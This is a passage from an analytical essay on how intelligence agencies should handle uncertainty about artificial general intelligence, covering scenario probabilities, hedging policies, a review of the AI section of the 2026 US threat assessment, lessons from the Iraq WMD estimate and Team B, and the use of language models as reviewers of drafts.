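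The economist George Shackle proposed replacing probability with potential surprise, a rating of how surprised a person would be if an outcome occurred. The ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a team with four futures can add a fifth without revising its ratings of the others. According to *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, Shackle regarded Shell's scenarios as the practical form of his idea.

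By contrast, Dhami and Mandel (2021) conclude in *Words or numbers?* that the benefits of using numerical probabilities in intelligence analysis generally outweigh the drawbacks. They also conclude that training and practice can reduce drawbacks such as the difficulty of getting numbers from experts. Dhami also worked on the surprise experiment. The two positions are compatible, since Derbyshire and colleagues offer their method as a complement to ordinary risk analysis.

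The strongest reason to assign probabilities to the futures is that readers will otherwise supply their own. Four futures drawn as equal boxes look equally likely, and a vivid story seems more likely than a dull one, even though every added detail makes a story less probable. A sensible compromise is to build the futures without numbers, so that nobody discards one for scoring badly, and add rough probabilities before the assessment goes out. *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) offers a version for teams that cannot agree on figures. It uses rankings and verbal likelihoods, and it records the assumptions behind each step so that others can check them.

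Teams that do use numbers must avoid treating the axes as independent. Suppose a team gives general AI by the end of 2032 a 30 percent chance. It thinks B's commitment would be strong in 60 percent of the worlds where that happens, because B's scientists would see it coming, and in 30 percent of the others. Then

state race: 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percent

late scramble: 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 percent

expensive bet: 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 percent

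slow spread: 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent

The overall chance of strong commitment is 18 + 21 = 39 percent. A team that multiplied 30 percent by 39 percent would estimate the chance of a state race at about 12 percent, which is a third too low.

The probabilities still apply only to these four boxes. "No general AI by the end of 2032" covers both an arrival in 2033 and no arrival ever, so a team that cares about the difference needs date ranges.

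### Policies that hold in all four futures

CNAS's recommendations to Washington are a good set to sort by how useful they are in each future, with Country A in Washington's place. Tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier models is worth funding in all four futures because it supplies the most informative indicators. So is a diplomatic channel with B on AI, which matters most in the expensive bet, where each side may misread the other. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that fewer leaders think they could win by attacking it or by reaching AGI first. Resilience is least useful in the slow spread, but it still has value there because banks and hospitals will depend on AI.

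Programs to soften AI's effects on society are useful mainly in the two futures with general AI. Preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI if B gets it first, which CNAS also recommends, is useful only in the state-race future.

CNAS also wants an exercise on when and how the US might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The exercise would cost little and be instructive in any future. Intervening could be worthwhile only in the state race. In the expensive bet, it would risk a war over a project that would have failed anyway. When deciding, A might not know which of these two futures it was in, because B would have pooled its chips in both.

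Some policies also push the rival from one future into another. Chip controls would slow B's project, but they might also convince B's leaders that general AI is worth a national effort. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, being denied advanced chips is one of the pressures that drive China to act. Pitz and Ferraz call such strategic interaction "peripheral" in ordinary scenario planning, and they map each actor's likely reactions in a tree. A team without time to build a tree can at least ask how B would respond to each policy, and whether that response would move B to another box.

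### Signposts and hedges

A government that has already adopted a plan can examine it with assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and three RAND colleagues set out in 1993. Planners list the plan's assumptions and pick out those that could fail within its lifetime. For each, they choose signposts, events that would warn them that the assumption is failing. They then choose shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedges, which prepare for its failure. Pavel and colleagues drew on the method to find the assumptions behind their scenarios, but made no specific policy recommendations.

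Suppose Country A plans to finish modernizing its air-defense network in 2036, assuming that nobody will have general AI before 2033. The testers' finding about month-long projects is a signpost. An agreement with Country B to keep AI out of attacks on each other's air defenses would be a shaping action, though it would do more to protect the network than to keep general AI from arriving before 2033. A manual backup that lets crews operate without the network is a hedge.

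The decision to buy the hedge may not depend on settling the argument about AGI. Suppose the backup costs $20 million and would prevent an average of $400 million in losses if general AI exists by the end of 2032, and none otherwise. It is then worth buying for anyone who puts the chance of general AI by that date above 5 percent, so analysts who put it at 10 percent and 90 percent should both vote for the backup. If the only hedge is a $300 million rebuild that would prevent the same losses, the threshold is 75 percent. The two analysts will then vote differently, and the minister has to decide which of them to believe.

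Waiting for a signpost before making that choice works only if the signpost appears early enough to act on. If the rebuild takes three years and the signpost, the testers' finding, is likely to come one year before general AI, the minister has to decide before it appears.

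## Reviewing a finished assessment for hidden assumptions

A minister who has to decide before any signpost appears is usually relying on an assessment that somebody else has finished. So are legislative aides, editors and senior officials with a day to comment on a draft. None of them can redo the analysis, and the text may include no table of hypotheses or list of premises. They can still work back from its sentences to what its authors believed about AGI, using four tests:

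1. Link each key judgment to the claims about AGI that it needs.
2. Move the assumed date of AGI ten years earlier and ten years later, and see which judgments change.
3. Trace each premise to its first source.
4. Ask whether a skeptic and a believer could both sign the conditional statements.

To link a judgment, the reviewer writes beside it which of the six claims contained in "AGI is feasible" would have to be true for the judgment to hold. These claims range from somebody being able to build AGI by a given date to outsiders being able to see it happening. If a judgment requires none of them, it doesn't depend on AGI and the reviewer can leave it alone.

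Ten years is a crude shift, but informed people's dates for AGI differ by at least that much, so a judgment that stays the same after the shift probably doesn't depend on the date. If the earlier date falls in the past, the reviewer can use next year instead.

Tracing a premise means following it from paper to paper back to its source, which may be an observation, a calculation or somebody's opinion. The reviewer then notes the source's date and any qualifying words that later authors dropped.

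The signature test works because people can agree on what would follow from a condition without believing the condition. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away can still sign "if AGI arrives by 2030, the rival will probably try to steal it". If they refuse, the statement contains some assumption besides the date.

### The AI passage in the 2026 threat assessment

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (March 2026) devotes about a page to AI. The agencies call AI a defining technology of the century and write that leading in it gives the US a "first-mover advantage". They call China the most capable competitor and say it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". They do not say whether they or China's leaders expect AGI by then.

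The terms AGI and superintelligence do not appear in the document, and its other mentions of AI are brief. In the foreword, the agencies say they expect AI to have a significant impact on national security. In the military section, they write that AI will help many armed forces find targets in real time, and in the section on China, they note Beijing's efforts to depend less on the US for chips and AI.

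The agencies have a reasonable excuse for the omission, since the assessment concentrates on threats "primarily during the next year". They may also say more in a classified version. But in the same document they forecast that the number of missiles threatening the US will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they judge that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. So the format allows long-range forecasts and explicit judgments about Beijing's intentions.

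The passage gives no AGI date, so the reviewer has to supply one for the second test. The table uses 2037, shifted ten years in each direction to 2027 and 2047. Both dates fall within the range of current forecasts.

| Judgment | AGI claims it needs | If AGI arrives in 2027 | If AGI arrives in 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China aims to lead in AI by 2030 | None | Still true, but the most important part of the contest may be over by 2030 | Still true, and mostly about ordinary AI |
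| Leading in AI gives the US a first-mover advantage | That success brings power, if AGI is the prize | The advantage could be very large, or could vanish once others copy the system | The advantage depends mostly on who puts ordinary AI to use faster |
| Advanced chips underpin the most advanced AI research | None for today's models; for AGI, that chips are the means that matter | Probably holds, because there is little time for another method to appear | May fail if another method replaces large models |
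| China is driving AI adoption at scale | None | Matters less, unless it also helps China to use AGI | Matters more |

The sentence about China's aim passes the first two tests as a statement of fact, though its importance changes a good deal. The claim about first-mover advantage does worst, because the size and duration of the advantage depend on when AGI arrives and what it is good for, and the agencies discuss neither. They use official likelihood terms, such as "probably", throughout the rest of the document but not in the AI passage.

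China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 is a good premise to trace. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the last three annual assessments. In 2025 the agencies described a Chinese strategy to displace the US as the "most influential AI power by 2030", and in 2026 they changed this to "global AI leader". Neither the 2026 sentence nor the text around it has a source, but the claim probably comes from the national AI plan that China's State Council published in 2017. If so, someone who reads the claim in both assessments has seen one piece of evidence twice. The plan also predates ChatGPT by five years, so it cannot show what Beijing now thinks about AGI.

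A skeptic and a believer could both sign the AI passage as it stands, but only because it contains no conditional statements and "leader" is vague. A reviewer can show that they interpret the passage differently by asking each of them what would make the sentence about 2030 false. The skeptic might answer that American firms and ministries still use AI more than Chinese ones do, while the believer might answer that an American laboratory has built AGI and no Chinese one has.

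### A better model on the next page

The agencies handle uncertainty better in the next passage, on quantum computing. They name a milestone, a quantum computer that can break current encryption, and write that no country has built one. They explain what would follow if one did, including the exposure of financial, medical and government data. They also call the timeframe for the transition to quantum computing unclear and list the obstacles, such as building machines with many more qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Readers could accept nearly all of this whether they expect a code-breaking machine in five years or expect none.

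The quantum passage has faults too. "Unclear" is not a probability, and the agencies apply it to quantum computing in general, so it may not cover the code-breaking machine. AGI is also harder to treat this way. Anyone can check whether a machine has broken an encryption method, but experts would argue about whether a system was AGI. An author therefore has to choose a milestone and define it. The AI judgment might then read:

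> Judging by its published plans, China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. We take "leader" to mean the country whose AI is both the most capable and the most widely used. We make no judgment on whether China's leaders expect AGI, meaning AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work at a similar cost. No country has built it, and we do not know when one might. If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2030, China's challenge until then will probably come mainly from its wide adoption of AI. If somebody does, a US lead in the best models could bring a much larger advantage, but only if the lead lasts and the US uses it in time. We have low confidence in both. We assume that the best models will keep needing large numbers of advanced chips. If a Chinese laboratory matched the leading American models with a small fraction of their chips, we would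 revise this judgment.

This version is an illustration, since the agencies may have evidence that supports a firmer claim. It is also several times longer than the original sentence, which matters in a document that has to cover the whole world. An author with more room could add date brackets and weights.

The rewrite still fails the signature test in one place. Someone who thinks AGI will come from AI that learns in factories and hospitals would refuse to sign the third paragraph, because on that view wide adoption is China's route to AGI and a lead in today's models may be worth little. The paragraph assumes that the current kind of model leads to AGI. The author should either state that assumption or add another condition for the other route.

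### How a guess becomes a baseline

The best-documented case of assumptions passing from one report to the next is the American estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002. The WMD Commission investigated the intelligence failure, and its 2005 *Case Study* uses the word "layering" for building one judgment on another without carrying forward the uncertainty of the earlier one.

The main example is Iraq's chemical weapons. The estimate put the stockpile at up to 500 metric tons, mostly because Iraq's own accounts had gaps and Iraq had the capacity to make more. Analysts then judged that Iraq had added much of this stockpile in the previous year, because satellite images seemed to show chemical munitions moving between depots. A postwar review concluded that the activity had nothing to do with chemical weapons. Each step depended on the one before, and readers of the estimate could not see how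 weak the first one was.

Analysts' confidence about one subject also raised their confidence about another. A senior analyst told the commission that the chemical weapons specialists had been coming to think Iraq did not have much of a program. Then a source code-named Curveball, who turned out to be a fabricator, reported that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. The chemical specialists reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other, and became more confident that Iraq had a chemical program. Analysts of a rival's hacking units could make the same mistake if they raised their estimate because colleagues felt sure about the rival's AI laboratories.

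The commissioners thought the original hypothesis, that Iraq had kept some weapons, was reasonable. But it became a presumption, and analysts began to require proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. Iraq had bought aluminum tubes with the same dimensions and material as tubes for rockets it had declared in 1996. When Iraqis said the new tubes were also for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, so contrary evidence could not change their minds.

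AGI forecasts are easy to layer because few readers check them. Suppose one paper gives a 70 percent chance that somebody builds AGI by 2032. A second paper takes that as settled and gives a 70 percent chance that Country B matches it within a year. A third takes both as settled and gives a 70 percent chance that B then uses it to disable its neighbor's air defenses. Each author writes "likely", and a minister who sees only the last paper reads 70 percent. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, which is "unlikely" on the US scale. (Other routes to the same attack would raise the figure somewhat.)

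Caveats can also remain in the finished assessment and still do no good. The Iraq estimate did acknowledge that analysts knew less about Iraq's nuclear program than before the 1991 Gulf War, but only on page 13, after stating twice that Iraq was rebuilding the program. A reviewer should therefore check both whether a caveat about AGI appears and where.

The most useful detail for AGI is that the estimate contained no notice of its lean towards worst-case analysis. Analysts told the commission they had leaned that way with American troops about to invade. By contrast, the CIA labeled a separate paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaida as deliberately aggressive analysis. An author who thinks AGI by 2030 is only 10 percent likely might still write as if it were coming, because that is the case to prepare for. This is legitimate if the reader knows about it, but without a label, the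 next author will probably mistake the worst case for a forecast.

### Team B and its premises

An obvious remedy is to bring in outsiders, which the US government tried in 1976. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, believed that the intelligence agencies had been underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. George Bush, then director of central intelligence, agreed to let three outside groups analyze the same data as the government's analysts. Two groups studied technical questions. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and is the group people usually mean by "Team B".

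Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) mainly accused the intelligence agencies of mirror imaging. American officials generally saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, and according to Team B the agencies had assumed that Soviet leaders did too. It was fair to question that assumption, and an analyst of China should likewise ask whether an assessment assumes that Chinese leaders see AGI the way American officials do. But Team B also states in its introduction that its members were chosen because they were known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

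Team B's premises shaped what it found. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff's chapter in a CIA retrospective, concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong, and that its specific corrections always made the threat look larger. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. Team B saw no economic limit on Soviet forces, though Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending and did not increase it for nine years. It even treated the lack of any intelligence on a new Soviet method of finding submarines as ominous. An assessment that treats a rival's silence about AGI as evidence of a secret program uses the same reasoning.

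Garthoff sides with the CIA, but the bomber figures don't depend on his sympathies. He also records errors that support Team B's original complaint. From 1963 to 1968 the agencies underestimated future Soviet missile numbers, partly because they assumed that Moscow would settle for a force no larger than America's. They had earlier erred the other way, forecasting in December 1957 that the Soviets would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when they actually had four. A panel of pessimists would have improved the estimates of the mid-1960s and made those of the late 1950s worse, and nobody at the time could be sure which kind of panel was needed.

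In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the makeup of the group on Soviet objectives had predetermined the outcome. The committee wanted future panels to be broadly representative. It found the two technical groups more useful because the outsiders and the government's analysts in them learned from each other. It also criticized the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous opponents.

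Two committee members defended Team B in separate statements. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that since the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them. He added that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the "missile gap". Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had tried to judge the quality of the arguments without asking which side was right. Wallop's point is strong, but hindsight now shows that Team B was mostly wrong on the details.

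In an introduction to excerpts from the Team B report, the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat, and says some of the same pitfalls persist in assessments of America's adversaries today. Garthoff, however, found that its direct effect on the estimates was small.

Moynihan rightly argues that a challenger should disagree, but when there is only one, readers cannot tell its discoveries from its premises. The WMD Commission wanted challengers who were "licensed to be troublesome", but it specified that they should take contrary positions of every kind. It considered taking only harder positions a flaw of Team B. A review of an assessment of a rival's AI program should therefore include both a group that expects AGI soon and a group that doubts it. Each should get the same file and deadline, and write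 down its probability of AGI before opening the file. If both groups find the same weakness in the assessment, that weakness is probably real.

### Devil's advocates

An agency with no sincere dissenter may appoint someone to argue against the prevailing view, but the studies that Artner and colleagues cite suggest that this can harden that view. One plausible reason is that people who have rebutted a half-hearted objection feel that they have tested their belief.

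Artner and colleagues nonetheless think that a devil's advocate or a two-team debate could be useful against judgments that an agency holds with high confidence, where groupthink is most likely. They reviewed one CIA paper that used such a debate to examine possible political outcomes in a foreign country. The format let its authors develop two hypotheses fully and avoid a bland compromise, but a reader could not tell whether analysts really disagreed or the debate was just an exercise.

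A reviewer who finds an opposing case in an assessment should ask whether anybody believes it, because a minister can learn something about whether AGI is near from a real division among analysts, but not from the fact that someone was assigned to argue one side. If an agency uses an appointed advocate, it would do better to have that person challenge the premise most judgments depend on, usually the date of AGI or the route to it, than the premise that is easiest to attack.

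### What stops a good review

Lack of time is the most common obstacle. Team B had twelve weeks and called that insufficient. Most of the people Artner and colleagues interviewed said many analysts find structured techniques too slow, especially for papers with short deadlines, though advocates reply that using them early saves time in editing. The WMD Commission found a deeper cause in the agencies' practice of rewarding analysts for the number of papers they finished. The four tests take less time than a full technique. A reviewer with an hour can link the key judgments and shift the date using only the text. Tracing takes longest, and may be impossible for a reviewer who cannot see the sources.

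A review team whose members share one outlook is harder to fix. After September 11, 2001, critics blamed the intelligence agencies for not sharing what they knew. In the Iraq case, the WMD Commission found instead that most analysts were thinking the same thing. Sharing more information would not have helped much. The dissents from the State Department's intelligence bureau, the Energy Department and the Air Force were at least somewhat closer to the truth than the majority view.

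Artner and colleagues describe the analytic line review, which can reveal a shared outlook. The reviewer collects everything an agency has written on a topic over a set period and checks whether the main judgment stayed the same, and whether the authors explained any change. For AGI, the reviewer could gather each paper on a rival's AI program since 2023 and record the AGI date it assumes. If the date moved by ten years and nobody explained why, the agency has been taking the date from outside sources. Reviewing papers one at a time cannot reveal this, and Artner and colleagues found that the agencies generally graded them that way.

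Agencies also depend on experts for technical judgments, and the people who know most about AI work at the companies that build it. The case of Iraq's aluminum tubes shows that relying on experts can mislead analysts even when there is no conflict of interest. CIA analysts were confident that the tubes were for enriching uranium partly because the government's own rocket experts had said they were more precise than rockets needed. Those experts later told the WMD Commission that they had not known what precision the Iraqi rocket or comparable American rockets required.

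A reviewer should ask technical advisers what they are comparing a model with. If a company's researchers say that a Chinese model is six months behind, the reviewer should ask which tests they used and whether they gave the same tests to their own older models. AI companies have an interest in the answer, as Anthropic does when it argues for tighter export controls. That interest does not make a company's judgment wrong, but an assessment should name the company behind each technical premise and, where possible, include a second opinion from someone with opposing interests.

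The last limit is a potential conflict of interest at the top of the US system. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that on October 4, 2026, the president put Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". It will coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in what Trump calls super intelligence, and it answers to the president and the White House chief of staff. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds that Clayton will lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The official whose office publishes the annual threat assessment therefore also runs a policy that the assessment's findings could support or undermine.

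It is unclear which way this would influence an assessment. A frightening account of China's AI would justify the task force, while a reassuring one would suggest that it was succeeding. Clayton had no part in the 2026 assessment, which appeared in March under Tulsi Gabbard, and there is no sign that he has influenced any judgment since. The task force's name is also not evidence that the government expects superintelligence, because Trump uses that term as a new label for AI in general.

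The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence sensibly said in 1978 that policymakers must define the questions and not the answers. That rule is hard to follow when one person does both. The next annual assessment would be more credible if somebody outside the director's chain of command reviewed its AI passage, and if dissents appeared beside the main judgment. Wallop complained that for years the agencies had put dissents in "little footnotes". Avoiding political pressure would not be enough to make the assessment right, since the WMD Commission found no evidence of such pressure in the Iraq case and the estimate was still wrong.

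### Language models as reviewers

A language model is an appealing reviewer because it can read a draft in seconds and has no career to protect. The agencies write in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence assessment that AI helps analysts understand immense datasets and generate new ideas. Scott Roberts's trial with GPT-4 was a modest start, since it produced a long list of assumptions and someone would still have had to pick out the few that mattered.

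Models are probably best suited to the clerical parts of the four tests. A reviewer could give a model the six claims and ask it to copy, word for word, every sentence that depends on one of them. Copied sentences are much easier to check against the text than a model's summary is. A model could also compare ten years of annual reports and list each place where "may" became "will".

The signature test is riskier to delegate to a model. A model can write what a skeptic would say, but it has the same weaknesses as a person appointed to argue that side. Its answers about AGI also reflect the leanings of its training data and of the AI company that developed it, so an agency that worries about relying on AI companies would still be relying on one. Before using a model, the reviewer can ask it for the probability of AGI by a fixed date, then ask models from other developers the same question.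 If the answers differ widely, the reviewer should have more than one model check the draft and compare their lists.

An agency could test models as reviewers by hiding false premises about AGI in a set of drafts and counting how many the models find, how many human reviewers find, and how many harmless sentences each group flags. The drafts should be invented, because a model has almost certainly read about the aluminum tubes in the Iraq estimate and would find that error from memory.
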